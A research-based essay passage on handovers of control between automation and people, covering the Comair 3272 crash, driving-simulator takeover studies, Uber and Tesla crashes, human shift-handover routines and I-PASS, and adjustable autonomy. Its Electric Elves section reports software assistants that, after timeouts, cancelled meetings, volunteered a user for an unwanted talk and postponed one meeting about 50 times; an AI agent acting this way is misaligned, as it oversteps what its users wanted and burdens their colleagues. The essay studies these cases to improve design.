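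| +2 seconds | The bank is about 140 degrees, so the aircraft is nearly upside down, and the nose is 17 degrees below the horizon |
| +5 seconds | The nose is almost 50 degrees below the horizon |
| +16 seconds | The cockpit recording ends |

All 29 people on board died.

Just before the disconnection, the autopilot was holding the control wheel about 18 degrees to the right to resist the roll to the left. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung to about 19 degrees left. The NTSB found that releasing the autopilot's input let the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, move rapidly to the left. The hidden correction had served the same purpose as the lean that kept the bridge drone in place, and the pilots lost it before they had their hands on the controls.

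The pilots had some evidence that something was wrong, because the wheel was turning right while the aircraft was banking left. But until about eight seconds before the upset, the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank did not exceed 30 degrees. By then the crew were dealing with their falling airspeed. The first officer was thanking the captain for pointing it out when the autopilot disconnected.

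None of the automatic warnings came in time. According to *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis that uses the crash as a lesson for car design, the autopilot would normally command a bank of at most 25 degrees. No alarm sounded when the aircraft passed that angle, and the first sign was the autopilot disconnecting at 45 degrees. A separate device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall started at about the same moment, but its designers had set it for ice-free wings. An ice-free wing on this aircraft stalls at an angle of 18 degrees to the airflow, and the shaker starts at 10. Wind tunnel tests showed that a thin layer of rough ice with a small ridge could make this type of wing stall at five or six degrees, before the shaker would start.

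Later simulator tests suggested that the pilots could have prevented the loss of control for most of the roll, even up to when the autopilot disconnected, by reducing the wings' angle to the airflow. The NTSB concluded that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the increasing force needed on the wheel and changed something. It also concluded that a warning when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's normal limit might have let them avoid the upset.

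Westair flight 7233, another EMB-120, is a useful comparison. Its crew felt the aircraft shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but the pilots had their hands on the controls from the start and regained control. The two flights also differed in other ways. The Westair pilots said they had switched on their de-icing strips, and their speed had been below target for about three and a half minutes, compared with 10 seconds for Comair. Still, the comparison supports the view that the pilots' readiness when they took control affected the outcome.

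The NTSB did not name the autopilot in its statement of probable cause. It blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for inadequate icing certification standards, for not ensuring that airlines used an approved de-icing procedure, and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds. Contributing factors were the crew's decision to fly slowly in icing conditions without flaps and the airline's unclear guidance on speeds. The autopilot seems to have worked as designed. But because it compensated for the ice silently, the pilots had less chance to discover the ice, and the aircraft was in a much worse state when they took over.

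Aviation authorities already knew about the danger. FAA's *Comair Flight 3272, N265CA* lists six earlier incidents in which EMB-120s lost speed in icing conditions and rolled without pilot input. The summer before the crash, Comair had revised its manuals to warn that an autopilot may mask changes in handling, and had banned using the autopilot in icing from unusually large droplets. But pilots could follow that rule only if they recognised the ice, and the autopilot was hiding one of the best signs of it.

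The NTSB therefore recommended that crews of propeller-driven airliners fly by hand whenever they switch on their anti-ice systems. It also suggested that keeping a light grip on the wheel would have made the pilots more likely to notice the autopilot's corrections. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* doubts that anyone would do this reliably, because people are poor at sustained monitoring. An automatic warning avoids that problem, but Woods and Sarter point out that a simple threshold often triggers too early or too late, and that a sound at every correction would soon become irritating. They recommend feedback that builds in stages as the automation has more difficulty or comes closer to its limits.

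### Eighteen incidents and accidents

*How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses 18 aviation incidents and accidents, tracing how mismatches developed between what the machines were doing, the crew's roles and the actual situation. One of its findings, as listed in Woods's *Risks Out-of-Control* (2025), is that difficulty in managing and changing the configuration of the automation can lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

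Comair's handover fits all three adjectives. The wheel swung the wrong way, and the pilots had to take over all of the roll control at once, at 45 degrees of bank. But the finding concerns what happens before such a handover. The crew of a modern cockpit has to decide which of its many automatic systems should be on, in which mode and with what authority. Rayo and colleagues found that crews can be unsure who or what has authority over a function, and that changes in the configuration can be hidden or poorly communicated. A crew that can't easily take back one function at a time may keep the whole configuration until it fails.

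They also found that one automatic system can hide another's fault by compensating for it, and in doing so can carry the aircraft into an unusual state from which recovery is even harder. In the earlier example of the growing pull to the left, the autopilot could be silently correcting for another automatic system rather than for ice or a failing engine. False alerts can also prompt crews to take the wrong action, so adding alarms does not guarantee that crews will be better informed when they take over.

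Time pressure makes all of this worse. Misbehaving automation needs a response and can also speed up events, including during busy phases of flight when the crew has less time than it expected. This is another example of the escalation principle, with the automation contributing to the escalation. Rayo and colleagues chose abnormal events, so their findings explain how handovers go wrong but not how often. One of the themes Woods lists is that crews play a central role in resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation.

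### How long does it take to drive properly again?

Researchers use driving simulators to cause handovers deliberately and measure the result. They usually measure takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing a button or touching the brake. This measure can be misleading because it doesn't show how well the driver drives afterwards, which is harder to predict than how quickly they get a hand to the wheel. The review cites earlier findings that the time drivers need to get physically ready does not change much between situations.

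In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what happens after control switches from the car to the driver. Their participants drove on a simulated motorway at up to 70 miles per hour while the car controlled its own speed and steering. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. The driver then had to drive by hand for a minute before the automation could resume. Merat and colleagues analysed data from 37 experienced drivers who already knew the simulator.

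In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds or so. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car wandered more within its lane, before both settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than 300 metres in 10 seconds and about 1.25 kilometres in 40. The drivers seem to have started correcting the car's path only when it needed correcting, much as an inexperienced plant operator waits for feedback. The small number of early corrections therefore doesn't show that they were in control.

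Drivers did better when the handover came at regular intervals. They made more small steering corrections and kept their eyes more steadily on the road. Merat and colleagues attribute this to knowing when to expect the handover. That probably helped, but the drives also differed in attention, because in the other drive the handover came precisely when people were looking elsewhere. The difference in lane-keeping between the two drives was also not statistically significant. The finding that drivers take tens of seconds to settle is stronger, since it appeared in both drives.

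In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues found that drivers took time to return to normal driving even when they were warned before a transfer. Twenty people in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa took a trivia quiz on a tablet, with a $15 bonus for a good score. The car asked them to take over 5 or 10 seconds before events such as roadworks or a slow vehicle. The drivers took over in 4.13 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.04 seconds), but in many cases their gaze took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern, and their steering took up to 30 seconds.

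Schwarz and colleagues conclude that there may be a gap of 15 to 25 seconds in which someone is officially driving but could easily miss a hazard. They inferred this danger from unusual driving and did not test it by staging a second emergency during the gap. Still, a car that stops helping as soon as it detects a hand on the wheel depends on the driver during this period.

Part of the difficulty may be physical. In *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) changed how strongly a real car responded to its steering wheel while the car was driving itself around a test track. The drivers knew about the change, but they still needed time to adjust their steering when they took over. The same could happen on an ordinary road if a driver who last steered at low speed takes over at high speed, when the same turn of the wheel has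 a larger effect.

### Averages and the slowest drivers

Most experiments give drivers an urgent reason to take over, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers with no deadline. Their 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read until the car asked them to take over, then did so once they felt it was safe. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* reports median takeover times of 4.57 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and 6.06 seconds for those who were reading.

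A designer who allowed six seconds, based on the second median, would have given about half of the readers too little time. Individual times ranged from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds for readers and from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds for people who were monitoring, so the slowest response came from someone with no other task. Eriksson and Stanton argue that carmakers should design for this range instead of for the typical driver.

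Some of the slow responses were probably choices, since the drivers were under no pressure. On the other hand, the car prompted a change every 30 to 45 seconds, so they got far more practice than someone who takes over once an hour. The experiment shows that a design based on the average would exclude many people, but it doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers would be in an emergency.

The three experiments measured different things, which is easy to miss when somebody quotes a single takeover time:

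| Experiment | Notice given | First response | Settled driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merat and colleagues | None | Few steering corrections for about 10 seconds | About 35–40 seconds |
| Schwarz and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds before an event | 4.13 seconds on average | Up to 30 seconds |
| Eriksson and Stanton | No deadline | Median 4.57 seconds when monitoring, 6.06 when reading | Not measured |

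*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies to find what affects average takeover time. Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

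The meta-analysis also found that the average and the spread rise together, so a change that slows the typical driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers even more. In Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the average, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take about 6.2 seconds. If a more absorbing task doubled the average to about eight seconds and the spread grew in proportion, that driver would take about 12 seconds, an increase of about six seconds compared with four for the average driver.

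Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the meta-analysis used each study's average, so individual drivers could have been much slower. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A car's average takeover time can therefore be good without reflecting the drivers most likely to crash. They also stress that the meta-analysis covered how long people took, not how well they took over.

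Speed and quality can conflict. Schwarz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared takeover requests made five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. So when urgency shortens takeover times, drivers may be saving the time by skipping these checks.

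People also use extra time if they have it. Before one planned motorway exit, Schwarz and colleagues' car gave an informational message, then a caution 10 seconds later and an urgent alert 10 seconds after that. Some drivers took over after about eight seconds, but the largest group waited about 22 seconds, until after the urgent alert. Takeover time is therefore hard to treat as a fixed human limit, since it depends partly on what the request seems to demand. One possible response is to vary the amount of notice, which is the idea behind *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025).

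In many cases, short notice is unnecessary. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* points out that experimenters have often given drivers 12 seconds' notice or less of roadworks or a merging lane, although navigation services can already warn of these much earlier. Drivers can also be warned early about a known motorway exit, though not about a real emergency.

### Two warnings from real roads

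On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to supervise. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly.

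The system detected a likely collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about three and a half metres away. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and named the failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop checking automation that usually works. These criticisms are fair. An attentive operator might have seen Herzberg without any help from the car, but nobody could have reacted to the alert in time.

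An alert at the first detection would have been more useful. Someone who responded in 4.13 seconds, the average in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, would have reached the controls with about a second and a half to spare. But a car that sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't classify would probably sound it constantly, and its operator would learn to ignore the alarm. This is the threshold problem that Woods and Sarter described in cockpits. An intermediate signal, such as slowing gently while the classification kept changing, could have given the operator a reason to look up without indicating an emergency.

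The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a similar pattern in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2022 it examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes that had video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

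The finding shows that the disconnection came too late to be useful as a request for help. It doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would get the blame, as some people concluded, because a system might also disconnect when it finally detects a situation it can't handle. A record of who was in control at the instant of impact can also be misleading about the crash, because for most of the preceding eight seconds the automation was steering and a person was supposed to be watching.

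### Hasn't automation made flying safer?

Investigators study accidents, so their reports cover the handovers that failed, not the many flights on which the autopilot worked throughout or a pilot took over without difficulty. Airliners have also become much safer during the decades when automation spread through their cockpits. On this view, accidents like Comair 3272 are rare, and automation prevents many more deaths than it causes.

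Much of this is right. Woods and Sarter accept that cockpit automation has improved safety, and report that most breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation have no significant consequences. Engines, weather forecasts and training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the safety gain is due to automation, but the evidence above does not suggest that airlines should remove it.

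But accident reports also leave out the mode errors that pilots catch and correct. Woods and Sarter think that bad consequences are rare partly because skilled crews compensate for clumsy automation by avoiding certain features or learning when to switch it off. The low accident rate therefore reflects pilots' rescues as well as the autopilot's reliability, so it isn't evidence that pilots no longer need support.

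In December 1991, the crew of a Boeing 747 cargo flight noticed a warning light for their navigation system, checked their instruments, and found that the aircraft was in a steep bank. It had rolled so gradually with the autopilot on that they hadn't noticed. The bank went past 90 degrees and the aircraft lost about 10,000 feet before they recovered. The NTSB asked the FAA to require a warning for excessive bank on all 747s. The FAA declined, partly because such events occurred less than once per 100,000 flight hours, which was within the design goal.

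However, the FAA also explained in its letter that this goal relied on pilots to monitor their instruments and detect the rare upset. If Bainbridge is right about monitoring, relying on pilots in this way becomes less safe as the autopilot becomes more reliable. Even if upsets are rare enough to meet the goal, the crew may not notice one when it happens.

The experiments don't have the same selection problem, because Merat and colleagues and Schwarz and colleagues did not choose their drivers for having crashed. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* also reports a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation in general, which found that side effects, such as poor performance when the automation fails, grow with the degree of automation. It calls this the lumberjack hypothesis. These experiments don't show whether automation is worth having overall, because automation fails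 far more often in them than in real life.

Automation can make the situations that reach a pilot more dangerous and still reduce the total number of accidents. Suppose pilots flying by hand face 100 dangerous situations in some period, and 1% of them end in an accident, which is one accident on average. Now suppose automation safely handles 90 of those situations and hands over the other 10, but 3% of these end in an accident because the pilots are out of the loop. The average falls to 0.3 accidents. If better handovers brought the risk back down to 1%, the average would fall to 0.1.

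## How do human teams hand over work safely?

Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and doctors often pass unfinished work to a colleague, and have developed routines for doing it. Some routines take a few seconds, while others include an hour of working side by side. Each routine has to establish what the receiver needs to know, who is responsible during the transfer, and how both people can tell that it has happened.

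### The exchange of flight controls

To hand control to a student, a flight instructor says "You have the flight controls." The student answers "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls." *Positive transfer of controls* (2008), a blog post on flight training, gives the FAA's recommended wording, along with a visual check that the other person has the controls. According to the magazine Flying, the routine prevents situations where nobody is flying the aircraft or where both pilots believe they are flying it.

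The student's reply tells the instructor that the student has accepted control, and the instructor's second call confirms that the instructor heard the reply. Whoever is giving up the controls keeps flying until the other person claims them, so both may briefly hold the controls at once, which avoids a gap when no one is flying.

*Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, a US Navy training text, requires every pilot to use the word "controls" and forbids vaguer words such as "it". This is sensible because "I've got it" could also mean that a pilot has spotted another aircraft. *You have the flight controls*, from AOPA, an American association of private pilots, adds that both people should know who is not flying. An instructor who keeps a light hold on the controls to help can leave the student unsure who is flying.

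The exchange includes almost nothing about the aircraft's speed, its plan or any correction being applied. It works because both pilots have usually been watching the same instruments and looking out of the same windows. The operator of the bridge drone could make all three calls correctly and still not know about the lean.

### Relieving an air traffic controller

An air traffic controller coming back from a break has not been watching the traffic, so the handover has to include a briefing. FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) explains that controllers' briefings vary and often leave things out. It divides the relief into four steps:

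1. The incoming controller reads the status displays and observes the traffic.
2. The outgoing controller explains what the displays don't show, and the incoming controller asks questions.
3. The incoming controller states that they have taken responsibility for the position.
4. The outgoing controller checks that nothing was missed and watches to see whether the new controller needs help.

The outgoing controller is responsible for the traffic until the third step, but the FAA's rules for the specialists who brief pilots and process flight plans make both people equally responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the handover briefing. The receiver must therefore ask about gaps and can't simply blame the other person for leaving something out. In a further amendment, in its *Explanation of Changes*, the FAA tells controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

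The first step also gives the incoming controller information that no checklist covers. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes noticing on arrival whether colleagues are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens. Their posture helps the controller judge how busy the next hour will be before anyone gives a briefing.

### Handoffs in four control rooms

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 handoff strategies in field notes from space shuttle mission control, Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre. They found 19 of them in at least one setting. In all four, people handed over face to face, and the outgoing person normally kept responsibility until the briefing was over. A physical change then showed everyone in the room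 who was in charge:

| Setting | Usual length of briefing | Sign that responsibility has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle mission control | 10 minutes | The incoming controller starts answering the audio system |
| Nuclear plant | 10–15 minutes | The incoming operator takes the seat at the desk |
| Railway dispatch | 5–10 minutes | The incoming dispatcher takes the seat and answers the audio system |
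| Ambulance dispatch | 1–5 minutes | The incoming dispatcher takes the seat and answers the audio system |

People take these signs seriously. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before the outgoing dispatcher had handed over.

The incoming person usually looked at the displays before or during the briefing, which left more time to discuss what the displays didn't show. Ambulance dispatchers, for example, had a map of vehicle positions, so instead of listing every position they mentioned problems the map didn't reveal, such as a vehicle whose mapped position was wrong or one with a broken stretcher.

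Shuttle controllers also passed on their team's view of decisions that might come up again. One outgoing controller thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during re-entry. The next controller, knowing this and the reason for it, could defend the decision if somebody reopened it. A log entry recording only that the unit was off would have been much less useful.

A handover also lets someone with a fresh perspective find mistakes. In 16 mission-control handovers, incoming staff asked 75 questions, and eight were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Mission control then scheduled an hour's overlap, during which the outgoing controller could correct misunderstandings. In all four settings, people finished short critical activities before handing over. Once, a shuttle controller delayed the transfer for several hours because the team had not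 yet diagnosed a fault.

Patterson and colleagues did not see anyone read information back to check it or cover topics in the same order every time, which is surprising because safety experts often recommend both. These practices may still be useful, since the observers had originally taken their notes for other purposes and the study did not test whether any of the strategies worked. Asking questions may also serve some of the same purpose as reading information back. For example, someone who asks what would happen if the leaking unit had to be restarted has shown more understanding than someone who repeats that it is off.

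### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* reports that 165 of the 226 people on board died, along with two rescuers. The disaster probably began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that one of its safety valves was missing.

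The platform had two pumps, A and B, that sent condensate, a light liquid fuel, into the export pipeline. One normally ran while the other stood by. During the day, workers isolated pump A for maintenance. Under a separate permit, they removed its relief valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, nobody tested the flange for leaks. The valve was not ready when the day shift ended at 18:00, so the workers left it for the next day (SPE's *Process Safety*).

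At the shift change, the workers discussed the pump but not the valve. The valve work was also missing from the control-room and maintenance logs (CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha*, 2013). The night shift knew that pump A was out of service but believed that work on it had not begun (IChemE's *Piper Alpha incident summary*). The planned overhaul had not begun, which made the mistake harder to notice.

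Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. Liquid was building up and would eventually have shut down the platform, so the operators decided to start pump A. The missing valve belonged in the module above, out of sight of the pump, so anyone who checked the pump would have seen nothing wrong (Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*). The official inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate had probably escaped through the flange in 30 seconds. This was the most likely explanation but not a certain one, because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived (IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*).

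The night shift did not learn that pump A had an open pipe where its relief valve should be. Reading the briefing back would not have helped, because the briefing didn't mention the valve. Asking whether anyone had opened any other part of pump A might have helped. So might an explicit plan for the obvious problem: if pump B stops, don't start pump A.

A better handover might have prevented the first explosion on Piper Alpha, but it would not have made the platform safe, because the inquiry found many other failures, including in the platform's design and emergency response. CCPS notes that some workers already knew about continuing problems with shift changes and log entries.

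### Do structured handovers reduce harm?

Hospitals have provided the best tests of whether better handovers prevent harm. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied a routine called I-PASS, which doctors in training used when they handed over patients at the end of a shift. The name stands for its five parts:

1. **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
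2. **Patient summary:** why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since, and the current plan.
3. **Action list:** what the next doctor needs to do.
4. **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
5. **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor restates the main points and can ask questions.

The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Nine children's training programmes in the United States and Canada took part. Each measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The study covered 10,740 admissions:

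| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Medication errors per 100 admissions | 12.0 | 11.1 (not significant) |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 (not significant) |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, without much extra time. Non-preventable harm did not fall, so the nurses collecting the data had probably not just become less thorough.

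But each hospital was compared mainly with its own past, so any other improvement during those months could have contributed. The nurses also knew whether I-PASS had started, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, the study can't show whether the five-part format, the training or the extra attention mattered most.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. One hospital's rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions, and without it the overall reduction is about 17% instead of 23%. The three hospitals without a significant reduction had also improved their handovers, so better communication didn't always lead to fewer errors.

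*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, a later study of 32 hospitals by Starmer, Spector and colleagues, found a larger effect. Harmful events related to handovers fell by 47%, and the share of spoken handovers in which the receiver gave a good summary rose from 31% to 83%. However, the harm figures came from the trainee doctors' own reports, and these doctors had just taken part in a long programme to improve their handovers.

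Randomised trials of I-PASS have been less encouraging. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, found only two, and neither showed a significant benefit to patients. In one, run in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, doctors' handovers improved, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error ran from a 26% reduction in harm to a 34% increase, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

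AHRQ still rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate, partly because later studies often measured outcomes, such as length of stay, that a better handover might not change much. It also notes that almost all the evidence of benefit comes from the people who developed I-PASS. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to improve handovers between hospital doctors more generally. Harmful events fell significantly in three of 16 studies and medical errors in three of seven, and none of four studies found lower mortality.

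I-PASS clearly changes what people tell each other, and it probably prevents some errors. A hospital that adopts it without the developers' help should expect a benefit of less than 30%, and perhaps none it can measure. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, surgeons used the contingency section less over time. That is worrying given what happened on Piper Alpha, because contingency plans are easiest to skip when everything seems stable.

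The danger of a handover may also depend on when it happens. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* examined 21,136 emergency visits that led to a hospital stay, about half of which involved a handover between doctors. It found no significant link between handovers and deaths. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* combined 14 studies of handovers between anaesthetists during operations, and found a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications. An operation is closer to a drone in flight, because the patient's condition can change while the two anaesthetists are talking. But 13 of the 14 studies were retrospective, and longer, harder operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift, so the handovers may not have caused all the extra harm.

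### What teammates need from each other

Routines like these depend on habits that people rarely write down. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) tried to describe these habits so that engineers could build machines to work with people. They start from what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and put shared goals ahead of some of one's own. Anyone who intends to stop taking part must tell the others, so an autopilot that disconnects without a clear signal breaks the agreement even if disconnecting was justified.

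Teammates must also be predictable to one another, because a person can plan only if they have a fair idea of what their partner will do next. Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. An autopilot that learns each operator's preferences may fly better on most days, but the next operator to take over has less idea of what it has been doing.

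Teammates are "directable" if others can redirect their work as conditions and priorities change. For an agent, Klein and colleagues suggest explicit policies that people can alter while it runs, such as a minimum distance from a bridge. Such policies make a change of permission easy to state, but it can still be hard to apply halfway through an action.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and it needs constant repair. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. Although everyone could see the display, the commander couldn't tell whether one staff officer had noticed the event, so he called to check. On Piper Alpha, the two shifts had lost common ground without realising it, because "out for maintenance" meant something different to each.

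The remaining challenges are largely about maintaining this cooperation. Agents need to understand what their teammates are doing, show their own status and intentions, interpret signals, negotiate goals and plan jointly. They also have to direct attention to what matters and limit the effort spent on coordination. The paper is an argument based on earlier research, so it gives designers a good list of questions but doesn't show how much each item improves safety.

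### How far does this apply to machines?

Software can pass on some information better than any person. It can record every command, sensor reading and change of mode, including details a person might forget by the end of a twelve-hour shift. If one program had linked both of Piper Alpha's permits to pump A, it could have shown anyone who tried to start the pump that a valve was missing.

But the important fact can still be hard to find among thousands of others in an exact record. Patterson and colleagues recommended automatic logs only as a supplement to conversation, because the logs of the time couldn't pick out significant changes, unusual plans or urgent priorities. A language model can now summarise a long log in seconds, but the summary could still leave out the lean or the missing valve, and the person reading it may not know enough to ask.

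People can often tell when a colleague hasn't understood. An outgoing controller may notice a long pause or an odd question and explain again. In 2004, Klein and colleagues wrote that few agents could read such signals with much understanding. Language models can now ask questions and respond to the answers, so a real briefing between a person and a machine is possible. Many handovers still rely on much weaker evidence, such as a hand on the steering wheel or a click on "Accept", neither of which shows that the person understands the situation. It would be better to ask the receiver a question that requires understanding, such as which way the drone will drift if they centre the stick.

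Responsibility is harder to carry over from human teams to machines. When two controllers share responsibility for a briefing, each can be questioned afterwards and has a reason to be careful. An autopilot has no stake in the outcome, so its share of the responsibility has to fall on the people who design, deploy or supervise it. If the organisation doesn't decide beforehand who those people are, the operator who took over last may get all the blame for a briefing the machine never gave.

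The people in Patterson and colleagues' study also had more time than a driver who gets five seconds' notice. Most of their handovers came at the end of a shift, and they could take ten minutes or wait until a problem was under control. Mission control also had on-call staff who might have to take responsibility at short notice. It partly solved this problem by giving them a 15-minute update every day, whether or not anyone expected to need them. The updates are much like the tracking that keeps an idle controller matched to a valve, except that a person needs time and attention to stay up to date.

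## When should an agent pass on a decision, and what if the receiver is slow?

Regular updates help only if someone can act on them, and the user may be driving, asleep or in another meeting when the agent needs a decision. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) noticed in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that earlier systems mostly had the agent make a single choice, either to decide for itself or to ask a person and wait for the answer.

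Waiting may be harmless when only the agent and its user are involved, but in a team it uses up other people's time. Suppose six people are due to meet at three and one of them is late. That person's software assistant could tell the others to start, but it might be wrong, so it asks its user. The user is the right person to ask and would give a good answer, but doesn't reply. The other five are still waiting at half past three, when the room booking ends, and someone who promised to be across town at four has to break one commitment or the other.

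The assistant may not know whether its question arrived. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that passes on a decision by email can't tell whether anyone has read the message. Without confirmation that someone has taken over, the transfer is abrupt no matter how long the agent waits.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues ran into this problem in their own office with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and post its user's location on a web page. Friday reached people through their workstations, handheld computers and phones.

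The first version learned rules from its user's answers. Whenever a decision came up, Friday asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. If the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, while the other attendees stood around in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without a reply. This helped at first, but in round-the-clock use the assistants made some dramatic mistakes:

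- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, after a time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

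The time limit stopped people from waiting, but it returned the decision to the agent even when the agent could not make it well. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Each followed a sensible rule, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else, and Friday never compared the whole series with one delay of about four hours.

### Planning more than one transfer

The researchers proposed the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that pass a decision between parties or buy time for it. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for changing the team's arrangements, such as postponing a meeting. In H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides if none comes. In HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting, keeps waiting for an answer, and decides if none comes. The sequence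 ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

If an agent can take a decision back, it can consult people it couldn't otherwise rely on. An expert who answers half the time is then a good first choice, though they would be a poor choice for a single, final transfer.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each one. For a strategy that asks a person, waits up to *T* minutes and then lets the agent decide, the calculation is

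*E*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) · [*q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] dt + *S*(*T*) · [*q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

Here *q*ₕ and *q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, allowing for likely mistakes. *W*(*t*) is how much value the team loses by having no decision until time *t*. *p*(*t*) is how likely a reply is at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that none has come by time *T*. The first term covers the cases in which the person replies in time, and the second covers the rest.

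### How long to wait

Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.5 per minute, so the average wait is two minutes, and a delay of *t* minutes reduces the decision's value by 0.25*t*². Waiting one minute subtracts only 0.25, but waiting ten minutes subtracts 25, more than either decision is worth.

If no reply has come yet, waiting a little longer might bring an answer that is better by 4. At 0.5 replies per minute, that chance is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 per minute. Meanwhile, after *t* minutes, the penalty for waiting is rising at 0.5*t* per minute. The agent should therefore wait until 0.5*t* reaches 2, at four minutes, and then decide for itself.

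| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.00 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 8.00 |
| Ask, then decide after 4 minutes | 8.27 |

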